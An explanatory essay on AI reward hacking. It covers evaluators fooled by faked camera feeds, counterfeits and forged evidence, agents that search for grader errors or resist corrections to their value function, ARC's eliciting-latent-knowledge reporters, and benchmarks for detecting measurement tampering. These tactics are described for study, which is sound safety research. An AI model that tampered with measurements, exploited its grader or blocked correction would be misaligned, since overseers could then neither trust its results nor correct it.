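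Gaming, however, covers errors that the equation separates. A reward model that classifies glass as diamond needs better recognition, while one that recognises glass but scores it as highly as diamond needs a different scoring standard. Both fixes improve the model, but they require different training data. Some gaming may be impossible to fix by improving the model. For example, no evaluator could have told for certain from the flat image whether the simulated hand held the object.

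Tampering can also produce a wrong valuation. Suppose an agent corrupts the feedback so that the reward model learns to value empty vaults. Later, with the camera live, the model correctly detects that the stand is empty and gives a score of 10. Leike and colleagues would classify this as tampering because of its cause, but in the equation it counts as wrong valuation.

### Where the analogy breaks

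Altering a picture of a panda to fool a classifier doesn't affect the panda, and someone can restore the file, ask a person for the right label and add the example to the training data. When an evaluator is fooled, the diamond may be gone, and correcting the score won't bring it back. This also makes corrections hard to collect, because an agent has to learn to avoid such outcomes without trying them first. Leike and colleagues give the examples of an email that an assistant should never send and a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients.

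People also rarely dispute the correct label for a picture. In the digit experiment, all the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. A whole situation may have no agreed label. One comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises this as an obstacle to adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. The method requires a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for each example. With images, developers usually assume that anything close enough to a labelled picture has the same label. They can't assume this about situations, and asking people about each one would be slow and expensive.

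According to another comment, good and bad cases may not have a smooth boundary between them. A tiny change to a business plan can slightly alter how the business behaves, which can make the difference between success and failure. The reply is that every plan still has some level of profit, however complicated the relationship between plan and profit, and that the difficulty lies with the tools for learning that relationship. This helps with profit, which someone can eventually measure, but not where people disagree about what would count as success.

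Human labels can also be manipulated, even for pictures. The post describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained classifiers to resist small changes to images and then searched for larger changes that still altered their labels. These changes had a size of at most 30, whereas two typical photographs differ by about 130. They also altered the judgements of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same size did not.

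If the people who define the true label change their answer along with the classifier, then c(x\*) = h(x\*), and by the definitions above there is no error. For a photograph, they could still check their answer by taking a longer look, or by consulting the original file or the animal itself. It is less clear how they could check a judgement of value if the same thing happened to it.

### Can human values have adversarial examples?

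Suppose a person knows every relevant fact about an outcome and rates it 10. The informed verdict F(s) is then 10, and the person has misjudged the outcome only if its true value V(s) is lower. If the true value is whatever this person values, V(s) equals F(s) for every outcome, and the third error is always zero. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether human values can have adversarial examples, and much of the disagreement is about what else V(s) could be.

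The argument that people's values can fail in this way is that people form them in a limited range of situations, and AI systems could take people far outside that range. They could give people new powers faster than moral ideas adapt, create entertainment more addictive than any current game or social network, or find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even a system that sincerely tries to find what people want most is searching for whatever gets the strongest approval, and it may find a flaw in their judgement before it finds something good.

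The objection is that a classifier can be wrong because people's labels provide a standard outside it, whereas a value system can't be wrong by its own standard. If there is an objective morality, AI systems should follow that. Otherwise, a person's values are the standard, so they can't be wrong. Values can be inconsistent or change over time, but those problems are different from being wrong.

One answer is that people's verdicts may become almost random in sufficiently strange situations, and it seems wrong to maximise a random verdict as if it were someone's real values. But every basic value is arbitrary in the sense that no further reason supports it. Someone comparing two utterly alien situations might also feel indifferent rather than rank them at random. If an argument then persuaded them to prefer one, it may have changed their beliefs about the situations but not their values.

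Still, some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child in familiar situations, or can defend after long reflection, has a better claim to be their own than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. A random judgment about a very unfamiliar situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray than the one learned in childhood.

Another possibility is that values apply to people's mental pictures of the world and not directly to the world. People would then reach no verdict on a situation too alien for them to picture. An attacker could also target the picture. For example, an ineffective charity may appeal to the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does. A donor who learned how little the charity achieves would presumably stop giving, so this is a fooled observation, and the donor's values may be sound. The same is true of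 a persuasive moral argument with a factual error or a logical gap, if the person would drop its conclusion once someone pointed out the flaw. An addictive game is a better candidate for misjudgement, because a player may know exactly how many hours it takes up and keep choosing it while wishing they didn't.

Reflection offers some protection, because people can check a quick intuition by reasoning about it and often feel confused when the two disagree. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, while classifiers fail on images almost identical to their training data. But intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that people can already overcome this protection in others, and an AI system could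 search much harder for ways to do so.

People recognise some cases in which their values misfire only later, or only with enough time, safe surroundings and honest discussion. A further argument, that the whole problem must be either hopeless or unreal, leaves these cases out. It runs as follows. If people can never recognise the cases in which their values misfire, nobody can correct them. If they can, as with addiction to social media, then their complete values already include the correction, and an AI system with an accurate model of those values would respect it. To cover the omitted cases, V(s) could be the verdict that a person would reach with enough time, safe surroundings and honest discussion. It could differ from today's informed verdict without any appeal to objective morality. However, nobody has this verdict when the score is due, and people may disagree about which conditions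 are the right ones.

The comparison with classifiers may offer a guess about how common people's bad judgements are, though one can doubt that it adds much else, because the available remedies are so different. Comparing these judgements to adversarial examples suggests that people judge well only within a small region that is hard to define, with errors all around it, whereas a comparison to software bugs suggests rare edge cases. The experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo can't show which is right, since it tested what people saw in under a second and not what they valued.

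Deliberate attempts to change people's values are hard to defend against for a different reason: nobody has a clear test for separating manipulation from useful information and good arguments. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the intended values. Blocking all outside messages would also block moral learning, which would be a large loss for someone still unsure what matters, though a small one for someone certain of a simple value.

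Successful manipulation replaces the evaluator with one who has different values. Suppose a person who knows all the facts would have given an outcome a 2 last year but, after months of conversation with an AI system, gives it a 10. No relevant fact about the outcome has changed, so repeating the facts to the person makes no difference. The new score is 8 points too high by last year's values but correct by the new ones. Comparing the scores shows that the person's values have changed, but not whether the system corrupted the person or the person learned to see the matter better.

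## Agents that score their own predictions

In most of the cases so far, the evaluator scores the agent after it has acted. An agent that plans can score its options before acting. It uses a world model, which represents how actions change the world, to predict the outcome of each plan. It then scores each predicted outcome with its own value function, which serves as the evaluator, and carries out the plan with the highest score.

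An agent that considers looping the vault's camera feed can predict both that the feed will show a diamond and that the diamond will be gone. Whether looping seems worthwhile to the agent depends on which prediction its value function scores.

### Scoring the predicted world

In the gridworld of Everitt and colleagues, a value function that counts diamonds in the predicted camera image gives a higher score to taping four fakes to the lens than to delivering the one real diamond. Delivery scores higher if the function instead counts diamonds in the predicted goal area.

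Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed replacing an external reward with a utility function that the agent applies to possible histories of its own actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues cite it as one source of a method in which the agent judges every future by the reward function it has now. They imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. An agent that cared about future reward would install the replacement, but one that used its present function would predict that it would do nothing useful afterwards and give the plan a low score.

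This protects the function but not its input, so a function of observations can still give a high score to a future full of fake images, unless the designer writes it to recognise every kind of fakery in the raw record. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) therefore proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its history, then compute utility from the model. If the model includes Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the agent can predict that programming the box would leave the world beyond it unchanged. Hibbard argued for this approach with two examples, and Everitt and colleagues object that he showed only how it works in specific cases.

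| What the agent maximises | Can it gain by rewriting the scoring code? | Can it gain by faking the camera image? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | Yes | Yes |
| Its present function, applied to predicted images | No | Yes |
| Its present function, applied to predicted outcomes | No | No |

The last row assumes that the predictions are accurate and that the function reads them correctly. Another drawback is that an agent that judges the future by its present function may resist a correction to that function, because the corrected agent would pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues count blocking such updates as a form of reward tampering. One of their hypothetical agents is supposed to learn whether people want rocks or diamonds, but it finds that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction.

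### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues propose to address faked inputs by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. A rule for reading their causal diagrams shows why this can help. If an observation can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative, so it may clean its lens but has no reason to cover it.

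An agent can score a plan using the beliefs it has when it plans or those it will have later. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the diamond is safe, and its reward is the probability it will assign to this tomorrow. If it looks through a clear lens, that probability has a 30% chance of rising to 100% and otherwise falls to 0%, for an average of 30%. If it covers the lens with a photograph and remembers doing so, it learns nothing from the image and the probability stays at 30%. Faking the image therefore doesn't increase the expected reward. But if the agent could also erase its memory of the photograph, tomorrow's probability might be close to 100%, so it would have an incentive to erase that memory. Scoring the plan with today's beliefs removes this incentive, because the agent knows today that the image would be fake.

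Rewarding an agent based on its beliefs works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly. In a hand-built gridworld, the belief might be a list of tiles with a probability for each object, so counting the diamonds is easy. In a neural network, the belief is a long string of numbers that nobody assigned a meaning to, and another program has to translate it into something like "one diamond in the goal area". Suppose that program was trained on ordinary scenes and gives the same answer for a diamond and for a projected image of one. The agent could then correctly believe that there is a projector in the goal area and still earn the reward, which gives it a reason to set up the projector.

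Hibbard's approach has a similar difficulty because nobody knows in advance what the learned model will look like. The designer has to describe what matters and hope the description matches the right structures in the model. ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns the same step, getting from what a system has learned about the diamond to a statement people can rely on.

Belief-based rewards can remove the tampering term from the error equation, but the other two errors remain. If the translator misreports a projected image, the points come from misread evidence. If the translator reports the projection correctly and the reward function still gives full points, they come from wrong valuation.

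### A million dollars

An online discussion of AI safety gives the example of an agent that wants a million dollars and has a good world model. The agent could hack its own mind or feed itself false sensory data to make itself believe it had the money. When it considers this plan, however, its world model predicts an agent with no money and a false belief, and its value function gives that prediction a low score. After the hack, the same value function would score the agent as having a million dollars, but that doesn't affect the decision because the agent makes it before the hack.

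The agent could also print a million dollars in counterfeit notes, and the world model would correctly predict a room full of counterfeits. If training has left the agent with a value function that rates counterfeits as highly as real money, the plan gets a high score, even though the people who trained the agent wanted real dollars. Discovering later that the notes are counterfeit won't lower the score, because the world model already predicted that they would be.

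To compare the plans, suppose that honest work has a 60% chance of earning the million, that the agent can fake its bank screen with certainty, and that the printing plan works 95% of the time. These are the average scores in dollars:

| Plan | Scored on what the agent will see | Scored on the predicted outcome, counterfeits counted as money | Scored on the predicted outcome, real money only |
|---|---|---|---|
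| Honest work | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Faking the bank screen | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfeiting | 950,000 | 950,000 | 0 |

An agent that scores what it predicts it will see fakes the screen. If it applies the same score to the predicted outcome, it counterfeits instead, which is worth no more to its owner. Only the design in the last column leads to honest work, and it requires changing both the value function and its input.

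In the counterfeiting example, the evaluator is the agent's value function, and whether it is fooled or misjudges the outcome depends on what the world model passes to it. The agent as a whole knows that the notes are fake, since it planned to print them. If the prediction passed to the value function includes "counterfeit notes" and the value function still gives full marks, it has misjudged the outcome, as an evaluator does when it knowingly counts a glass replica as a diamond. If the prediction includes only "a million dollars in notes", the value function is fooled because it lacks evidence that another part of the agent has. Passing on the missing fact would then be enough to correct the score.

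### Searching for a grader's errors

Some AI safety researchers see a more general danger in this arrangement. Suppose a designer builds one component that proposes plans and another, the grader, that rates them. The first component's only aim is to find the plan with the highest rating. The designer hopes the grader will give high ratings only to good plans, but errors in a plan's favour also raise its rating, so the first component is partly searching for plans that the grader overrates.

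This can happen without any tampering with the grader. The grader may be a mathematical function, or the rating Albert Einstein would hypothetically give a plan after thinking about it for a while. The problem arises if some plan would get an undeserved high mark and the search can find it.

The researchers illustrate the difference with two imaginary children. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. They act alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and she unknowingly rates plans a little higher if they involve him. As the second child learns to predict her ratings, he starts spending time near the gym teacher. If he became clever enough, he might find an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan a perfect mark. The first child could find the same argument, but it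 wouldn't help him work hard or behave well.

The underlying statistical effect is called the optimizer's curse. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to have overestimated it. How much this matters depends on the kind of errors. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus the grader's error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 plans then has an average score of about 2.2, and the highest-scoring of a million has an average score of about 6.9. Half of each score is error, so both the average error and the average true value of the chosen plan rise from about 1.1 to 3.4. Searching more plans is therefore still worthwhile, even though the score overstates the chosen plan's value by more.

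Rare, enormous errors are different. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is worthless but makes the grader return 1,000, far above any honest score. A search through 10 random plans has a 0.01% chance of including such a plan, and a search through 10,000 has about a 10% chance. A search through a million will almost certainly find one and choose it. The case against maximising a grader's output therefore depends on such errors existing and on the search being wide enough to reach them. The adversarial examples for image classifiers make it plausible that learned graders have such errors. A contributor to the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* makes it plausible that human graders have them too, by asking whether anyone should believe a 30,000-word book that a genie had perfectly optimised to convince them.

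A grader can discount estimates that look too good, which is the standard statistical remedy. But the right discount depends on how the grader's errors are distributed, and if the grader estimates that distribution wrongly, a wide search can exploit this mistake too.

The same researchers give three examples of graders for an agent that is supposed to make diamonds:

| Grader | A plan it would overrate | Source of the error |
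|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds the plan yields over the next century | A long sequence of actions that impairs their thinking when they study it, so that they stop early and return a huge number | Misread evidence |
| A program predicts the world in 100 years and a simple formula counts the diamond crystals | Having many diamonds at the moment of the count and few before or after | Wrong valuation |
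| The same program and formula | A plan whose consequences the program predicts wrongly | Wrong prediction |
| The same program and formula | Producing something that meets the formula's faulty definition of a diamond | Misread evidence or wrong valuation |
| A learned, human-like concept of diamond, whose strength of activation is the score | Making objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do | Misread evidence or wrong valuation |

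The classification in the last column isn't theirs. It remains undecided for the formula's definition and the learned concept because, as in the Atari reward models, recognition and valuation may not be separate steps.

Wrong prediction is a possibility that arises only because the agent scores outcomes in advance. Write ŝ for the predicted outcome and s for the one that really follows. The error in a plan's score is then

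E(ŝ) − V(s) = [E(ŝ) − F(ŝ)] + [F(ŝ) − F(s)] + [F(s) − V(s)]

The first bracket is the error from misreading the prediction, the second is the error from predicting wrongly, and the third is wrong valuation. For instance, an agent that counts counterfeits as money expects to print a million dollars, but the press breaks after 800,000. With a true value of 0, the split is

1,000,000 − 0 = 0 + 200,000 + 800,000

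The wrong prediction counts as a fooled observation, because the value function would have given a lower score given information about the press. An agent can also discover this kind of error by acting on the prediction. If its world model wrongly predicts that some process turns gravel into diamonds, it will try the process, still have gravel and so have a reason to correct the model. The agent gets no such surprise from counterfeits it is content with.

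Picking a simpler goal doesn't solve the problem. Planting flowers is easier to describe than human values, but a grader for flower-planting also has errors that a wide enough search could find. However, a grader that gives 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 for everything else, is safe to maximise. The researchers accept this and restrict their claim to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, which are the plans people would want a powerful planner for. They also exclude someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun, because that person uses a grader but doesn't search all possible afternoons for the one that would get the highest mark.

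### Diamonds and Liemonds

The person who opened the discussion doubted that a capable agent would conduct such a search against its own value function. ChatGPT has to withstand deliberate attacks because some of its users try to break it, but there is no obvious attacker inside an agent targeting its values.

One reply is that the attack comes from the agent's own planning. The example is an agent made of three networks: a value network that estimates how good a state of the world is, an action network that suggests promising actions, and a world model that predicts their results. The agent explores many sequences of actions, building on those that look best, and takes the first step of the sequence that leads to the highest estimated value. If some strange state would make the value network return an abnormally large number, planning with the other two networks is in effect a search for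 that state.

An agent can do this without malice. The discussion compares it to a role-playing game in which the person running the game has planned an epic final battle. The players discover that the rules let them combine bread, garlic and a weak healing potion to make an enormous explosion, and they blow up the final enemy. They are playing as well as they can under flawed rules, not trying to ruin the evening.

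The participants made the dispute precise by inventing the "Liemond", a fake that an agent's value function can't distinguish from a diamond. Liemonds are so much easier to produce that an agent could score many times more by making them instead of diamonds. The agent learned to want diamonds in training, where it encountered only real ones. Both sides accept that it would mistake a Liemond it came across for a diamond, but they disagree about whether it would set out to make Liemonds.

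People who expect Liemonds imagine a general-purpose planner that uses its world model to find ways of raising its value score. Such a planner could think of a Liemond without ever having seen one. If it can think of starting a restaurant or a printing shop to make money, it can also think of printing the money. They compare it to a person who learned to value saving lives by dealing with living people, and then concludes that freezing heads for later upload into a computer would save many more. Nothing in that person's past rewarded the idea, but they reached it through a general ability to reason.

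The other side replies that an agent plans to reach the bar or get diamonds, not to get a high value score, which only helps it learn and choose. Making Liemonds takes different steps from making diamonds, and training has reinforced only the steps that lead to diamonds. The agent is therefore in the habit of thinking about geology and jewellers, not about loopholes in its own concept of a diamond. If it is unsure what a diamond is, it can look the word up or find out what people put in engagement rings, and what it learns will mostly help it find real diamonds.

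*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* makes the same point more generally, arguing that values direct an agent's search and so aren't what the search optimizes against. On this view, an agent's taste for sweets can be vague and easy to fool and still reliably lead it to sweets. ChatGPT is a partial example, since many inputs make it misbehave but it doesn't search for them.

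### Which plans the agent considers

The two sides agree about some designs. One is an agent that considers possible histories h of the world, including its own action, and samples one with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

Here U is the agent's score for a history, the sum runs over all histories, and T sets how strongly the sampling favours high scores. At a high T the agent chooses almost at random, and as T approaches 0 it always picks the highest score.

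Suppose the agent makes diamonds and scores 10 in a million possible histories, and makes Liemonds and scores 50 in just one. The chance that it picks the Liemonds is about 0.3% with T at 5 and 99.8% with T at 2. The value function has the same exploitable error in both cases, and only the strength of the search differs. Both sides accept that such an agent needs a value function without exploitable errors.

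Those who expect diamonds object that no real agent could plan this way, because it can't score every history before choosing one. It has to generate a limited number of candidates, and its choice depends on where those candidates come from. Their example is a program that classifies pictures as faces. Searching all possible images for the highest face score would probably turn up meaningless patterns. But if the search covered only 10,000 pictures from a generator trained on photographs of people, the five with the highest scores would probably all be faces. Likewise, an agent whose plans come from experience with diamonds would be choosing mostly among plans for getting diamonds.

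The reply is that 10,000 candidates is a modest search. Picking the best of 10,000 provides about 13 bits of selection, equivalent to halving the options 13 times. This is safe only if finding a Liemond takes more bits than that. If one plan in 100,000 is bad, as in the earlier calculation, it would take about 17. Narrowing the search also may not remove the bad plans in particular. If restrictions on the agent's thinking remove all but 5 of 1,000 bad plans, a good search may still find one. Improving the world model should make the agent better at finding both good and bad plans.

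The agent's inability to list every history may also matter less than it seems. For world models with a suitably simple structure, efficient methods can sample from the formula without examining every history, and a neural network might learn to approximate it. Either way, the agent would come close to the exhaustive search that is impossible according to the objection.

### How training shapes the search

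Much of the remaining disagreement is about what training teaches the actor, the part of the agent that proposes actions. In many designs, the actor learns from the value function's scores. If the value function slightly overrates blue diamonds, the actor learns to favour them, and an agent with access to blue paint may start painting its diamonds. Those who expect Liemonds conclude that the actor picks up information about the value function's errors without ever inspecting the function itself.

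They also describe how a general tendency to exploit errors could survive training. In their example, the actor finds a bug in the value function every 100 steps, and people's labels take 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, training reinforces whatever led the actor to the bug. The reinforcement then stops, but nothing penalises the actor before it finds the next bug, because the labels correct only the value function. The other side answers that the habits which lead to real diamonds gain strength throughout, so the tendency to try odd tricks becomes relatively weaker. The numbers are invented, and no experiment in the discussion tests whether the tendency fades.

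Both sides agree that it would be dangerous to stop correcting the value function while the actor kept learning. The frozen Atari reward models are evidence for this. Those who expect diamonds assume that a capable agent's value function will keep updating while the agent is in use. Their opponents reply that the agent will enter new settings with new kinds of Liemonds, and that in many of those settings nobody will be able to label the results.

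The optimistic case depends on training that rewards diamonds and not Liemonds. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how such training might go. It offers this story as a template that should work for some good design choices, without confidence that events would follow it closely. A December 2022 update adds that the intended result isn't an agent that maximises diamonds, which the post considers extremely hard to get. The agent in the story therefore has several values, including diamonds, and may have less reason to look for a way to score millions of points on one of them.

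Real training often fails to meet the condition. The judge that approved empty answers rewarded them, and the reward models that Wen and colleagues used favoured persuasive errors. The optimists themselves expect an agent that earned reward for fakes during training to look for more of them later. Evidence that coding agents seek out weaknesses in their graders therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the agents' training may have rewarded them for doing so.

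An agent might also change how it relates to its own values as it becomes more capable. According to a comment headed *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against*, the optimists describe a young system, in which planning still serves a loose collection of learned drives. A more mature system would work out what its drives are, notice that they conflict and combine them into a single utility function. Its planning would then aim at that function, including any errors in it. This depends on whether consistency pushes a capable agent toward one explicit function, which the optimists doubt. They expect a self-reflective agent to notice that its evaluations are fallible and to avoid lines of thought likely to fool it.

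That kind of caution prevents some failures better than others. An agent can predict that simulating a hostile superintelligence might corrupt its judgement, and decide against it because its present values rate that result badly. But if its values count Liemonds as diamonds, nothing it could predict about making them would look like a mistake.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "adversarial", which suggests an opponent who wants to minimise the number of diamonds while maximising the score. One contributor proposes a weaker requirement, that strong selection for the score should still produce comparably strong selection for what people want. An agent could fail this test without working against anyone. But if diamonds and Liemonds need the same scarce resource, such an agent acts more like an opponent. With enough energy to make either 10 diamonds or 1,000 Liemonds, an agent that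 only wants a high score will make no diamonds, just as an opponent would.

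## Defences that correct what the evaluator knows

An agent that plans to loop a vault's camera feed can predict that the diamond inside will be gone, so the AI system may already contain the information that would lower the evaluator's score. Some defences try to extract this information and give it to the evaluator. Others change how the agent learns so that it gains nothing by misleading the evaluator.

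### Asking the predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the ARC report behind the diamond example, works out what extracting such facts would involve. The AI in its example building, the SmartVault, contains a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow. People rate samples of these predictions, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search then picks the actions whose predicted footage gets the highest rating. Because the design scores predicted images, it gives the AI an incentive to fake what the cameras show.

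The owner could install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. It may fail against sophisticated plans, and it leaves the owner adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The paper argues that if the predictor correctly forecasts what a disconnected camera will show, it must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. If the reporter answers "no", the evaluator can reject the plan without understanding how the diamond would be stolen.

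### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does. The reporter learns to give the same answers as those people. The hope is that it will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

To test this hope theoretically, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room, together with the probabilities that link them. The two nets can contain different variables. A person may think of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor tracks what is at each point in space.

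One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds where the predictor has placed the diamond and works out which of the person's categories that location falls in. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person watching the footage would believe.

If people get every training case right, both reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same training error. They differ only when a plan would fool people. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the procedure rules out the human simulator, not that training would produce it.

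Mistakes in the labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and a convincing fake fools them in 10. The direct translator's output differs from 10 labels and the human simulator's from none, so the simulator scores better in training. Labelling ten times as many scenes at the same error rate raises the translator's mismatches to 100. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that a different answer is better, and training AI critics to point out how a label might be wrong. But they consider the problem that remains when every label is correct more fundamental.

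The argument probably still matters for real neural networks, even though they are not tidy Bayes nets. A reliable training method should also work in the simple case, and a messier predictor is unlikely to make honest reporting easier.

### Attempts to separate the reporters

The rest of the work proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case where it could fail. The builder first tries better data, from a person who operates the vault and deliberately tampers with the camera. This operator knows what happened, so they can correctly label cases that an observer would get wrong. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities and the operator uses number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then makes the same mistake, which training can penalise.

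But a reporter that imitates a person patient enough to check all hundred vulnerabilities would pass, and it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people such facts, though this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. People could also adopt the predictor's net, but that net may have no variable for "diamond".

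The builder next tries penalising features of the human simulator directly:

| Feature that training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor could be even more complex |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached | Simulating a person may be cheap enough on the training cases |
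| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | The simulator needs the finished footage | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
| Compatibility with many predictors | The simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | A simulator could memorise one predictor and answer nonsensically for all others |

In the third row's failure, a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the theft may or may not happen, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early could reply "safe" as soon as it establishes that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is.

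Of these ideas, Christiano and colleagues consider penalising computing time the most promising, because someone might find training questions on which the translator's shortcut saves a lot of computation. Their counterexamples are all hypothetical. They show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but not how often an ordinary reporter would mislead anyone. The lack of a guarantee matters most to people who want a method that still works when AI systems are much more capable than their overseers.

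### Questions beyond the camera

The problem is broader than the sensor tampering that motivates it. People on camera may look safe and happy because the camera faces a moving picture, because machines built to resemble people have replaced them, because they are actors, or because tiny computers control some of their neurons. In each case, the footage looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish these cases from the ordinary one, in which people went about their lives and a working camera recorded them.

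Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. In their example, someone swaps a chair for an identical one, piece by piece, between 7:05 and 7:06. Whether it is still the same chair may be a matter of taste, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing happened to it is plainly false.

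"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" places both the question "How good are the consequences of this action?" and subtle manipulation far outside its scope. For example, a brilliant marketer might design a ten-second advertisement that leads a woman, five years after seeing it, to devote herself to making paperclips. A reporter could truthfully confirm that she is alive, fed and free, and nothing in her history would look wrong to her. The proposed remedy compares her with the people she would have become after seeing other advertisements, rather than using the reporter to detect the manipulation. Nearly all of those people would think the paperclips a poor outcome.

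For larger questions of value, Christiano and colleagues sketch a chain of delegation. People use the reporter's answers to judge which near-future versions of themselves are safe and well, and leave the next decision to those versions, who do the same. At each step, the reporter supplies facts and people judge what is good. The chain can still go astray if each version makes a small error, and Christiano and colleagues regard this risk as much the same as in life without AI.

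### Detecting false measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied part of this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example in their datasets is a text describing some events, with several yes-or-no measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. All measurements are correct in the trusted examples, but the untrusted examples include fake positives, in which every measurement indicates success although the outcome did not occur. The detector has to distinguish these from real positives without access to the true outcomes for the untrusted examples.

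Trusted examples could come from early in training, when an AI system still imitates people and humans can rule out tampering. Reinforcement learning would later produce behaviour that nobody fully understands.

In the first dataset, a protector and a robber run short pieces of Python code on a list that initially holds a diamond. The measurements are the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, and the protector has already overwritten the other two checks.

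The second dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. GPT-4 also predicts what an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a phone call to the bank and the record of transactions. In some stories, the AI forges the evidence. The third dataset is more convoluted. It lists conditions that trigger edits to a passage, such as adding a reference to a film. The detector must decide whether the last condition held, even though other conditions can cause similar edits.

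In the fourth, the task is to judge whether a computer program is correct, and the measurements are its test results. One faulty program is meant to add two numbers but doubles the first instead, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The tests are incomplete rather than tampered with, but the detector's job is the same.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Accuracy in predicting single measurements |
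|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond code | 25,000 per version | 20% | 8% | 0.97 |
| Stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 0.92 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 0.84 |
| Program correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 0.77 |

The last column gives the chance that the underlying language model ranks a random positive measurement above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Roger and colleagues score each detector similarly, by how often it ranks a real positive above a fake one.

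One simple baseline is to train a model on the trusted examples alone, in the hope that it learns to recognise the outcome itself. A second is to train a model to predict the measurements on all examples, in the hope that it will be less confident about fakes. Most of the other techniques start from this second model and train a probe on its internal activity.

One probe is trained to detect evidence of tampering by separating trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something interfered with at least one measurement. Another, the dirtiness probe, learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the assumption that fakes look less like the trusted cases than real successes do. A third technique erases the model's internal signal for "all measurements are positive", which real and fake positives share, then trains a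 probe on the trusted examples. A fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, withholds some untrusted examples when training the model to predict the combined verdict, so that it is less likely to link signs of tampering to that verdict.

No technique did best on every task. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, while exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines failed or ranked fakes above real successes. The same probe clearly beat the baselines on text properties. On program correctness, the baselines beat the more elaborate techniques, and no technique came near a model trained on the true answers. Four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond code, but the paper contradicts itself about their performance. Its discussion describes them as well short of a model trained on the true answers, while its summary table shows them close to it.

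### Failed attempts and single measurements

The most successful probe learns from tampering attempts that partly fail. Suppose an agent has stolen the diamond and tries to falsify three measurements, each with an independent 90% chance of success. It falsifies all three 73% of the time, and the measurements disagree the other 27%. If the chance of success rises to 99% per measurement, they disagree only 3% of the time. If one action defeats every measurement at once, they never disagree. A more capable agent could therefore leave the probe much less to learn from. Roger and colleagues say that their text and program datasets lack strong evidence from failed attempts, which they think makes those datasets considerably less realistic.

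The technique also needs several measurements of the same outcome, and many tasks provide only one. A website may record how long people stay but have no second measure of whether they are satisfied. The other probes can work with a single measurement, but they did worse on the stories. Software is the most natural source of redundant measurements, because a program can have dozens of tests, but none of the techniques helped much there.

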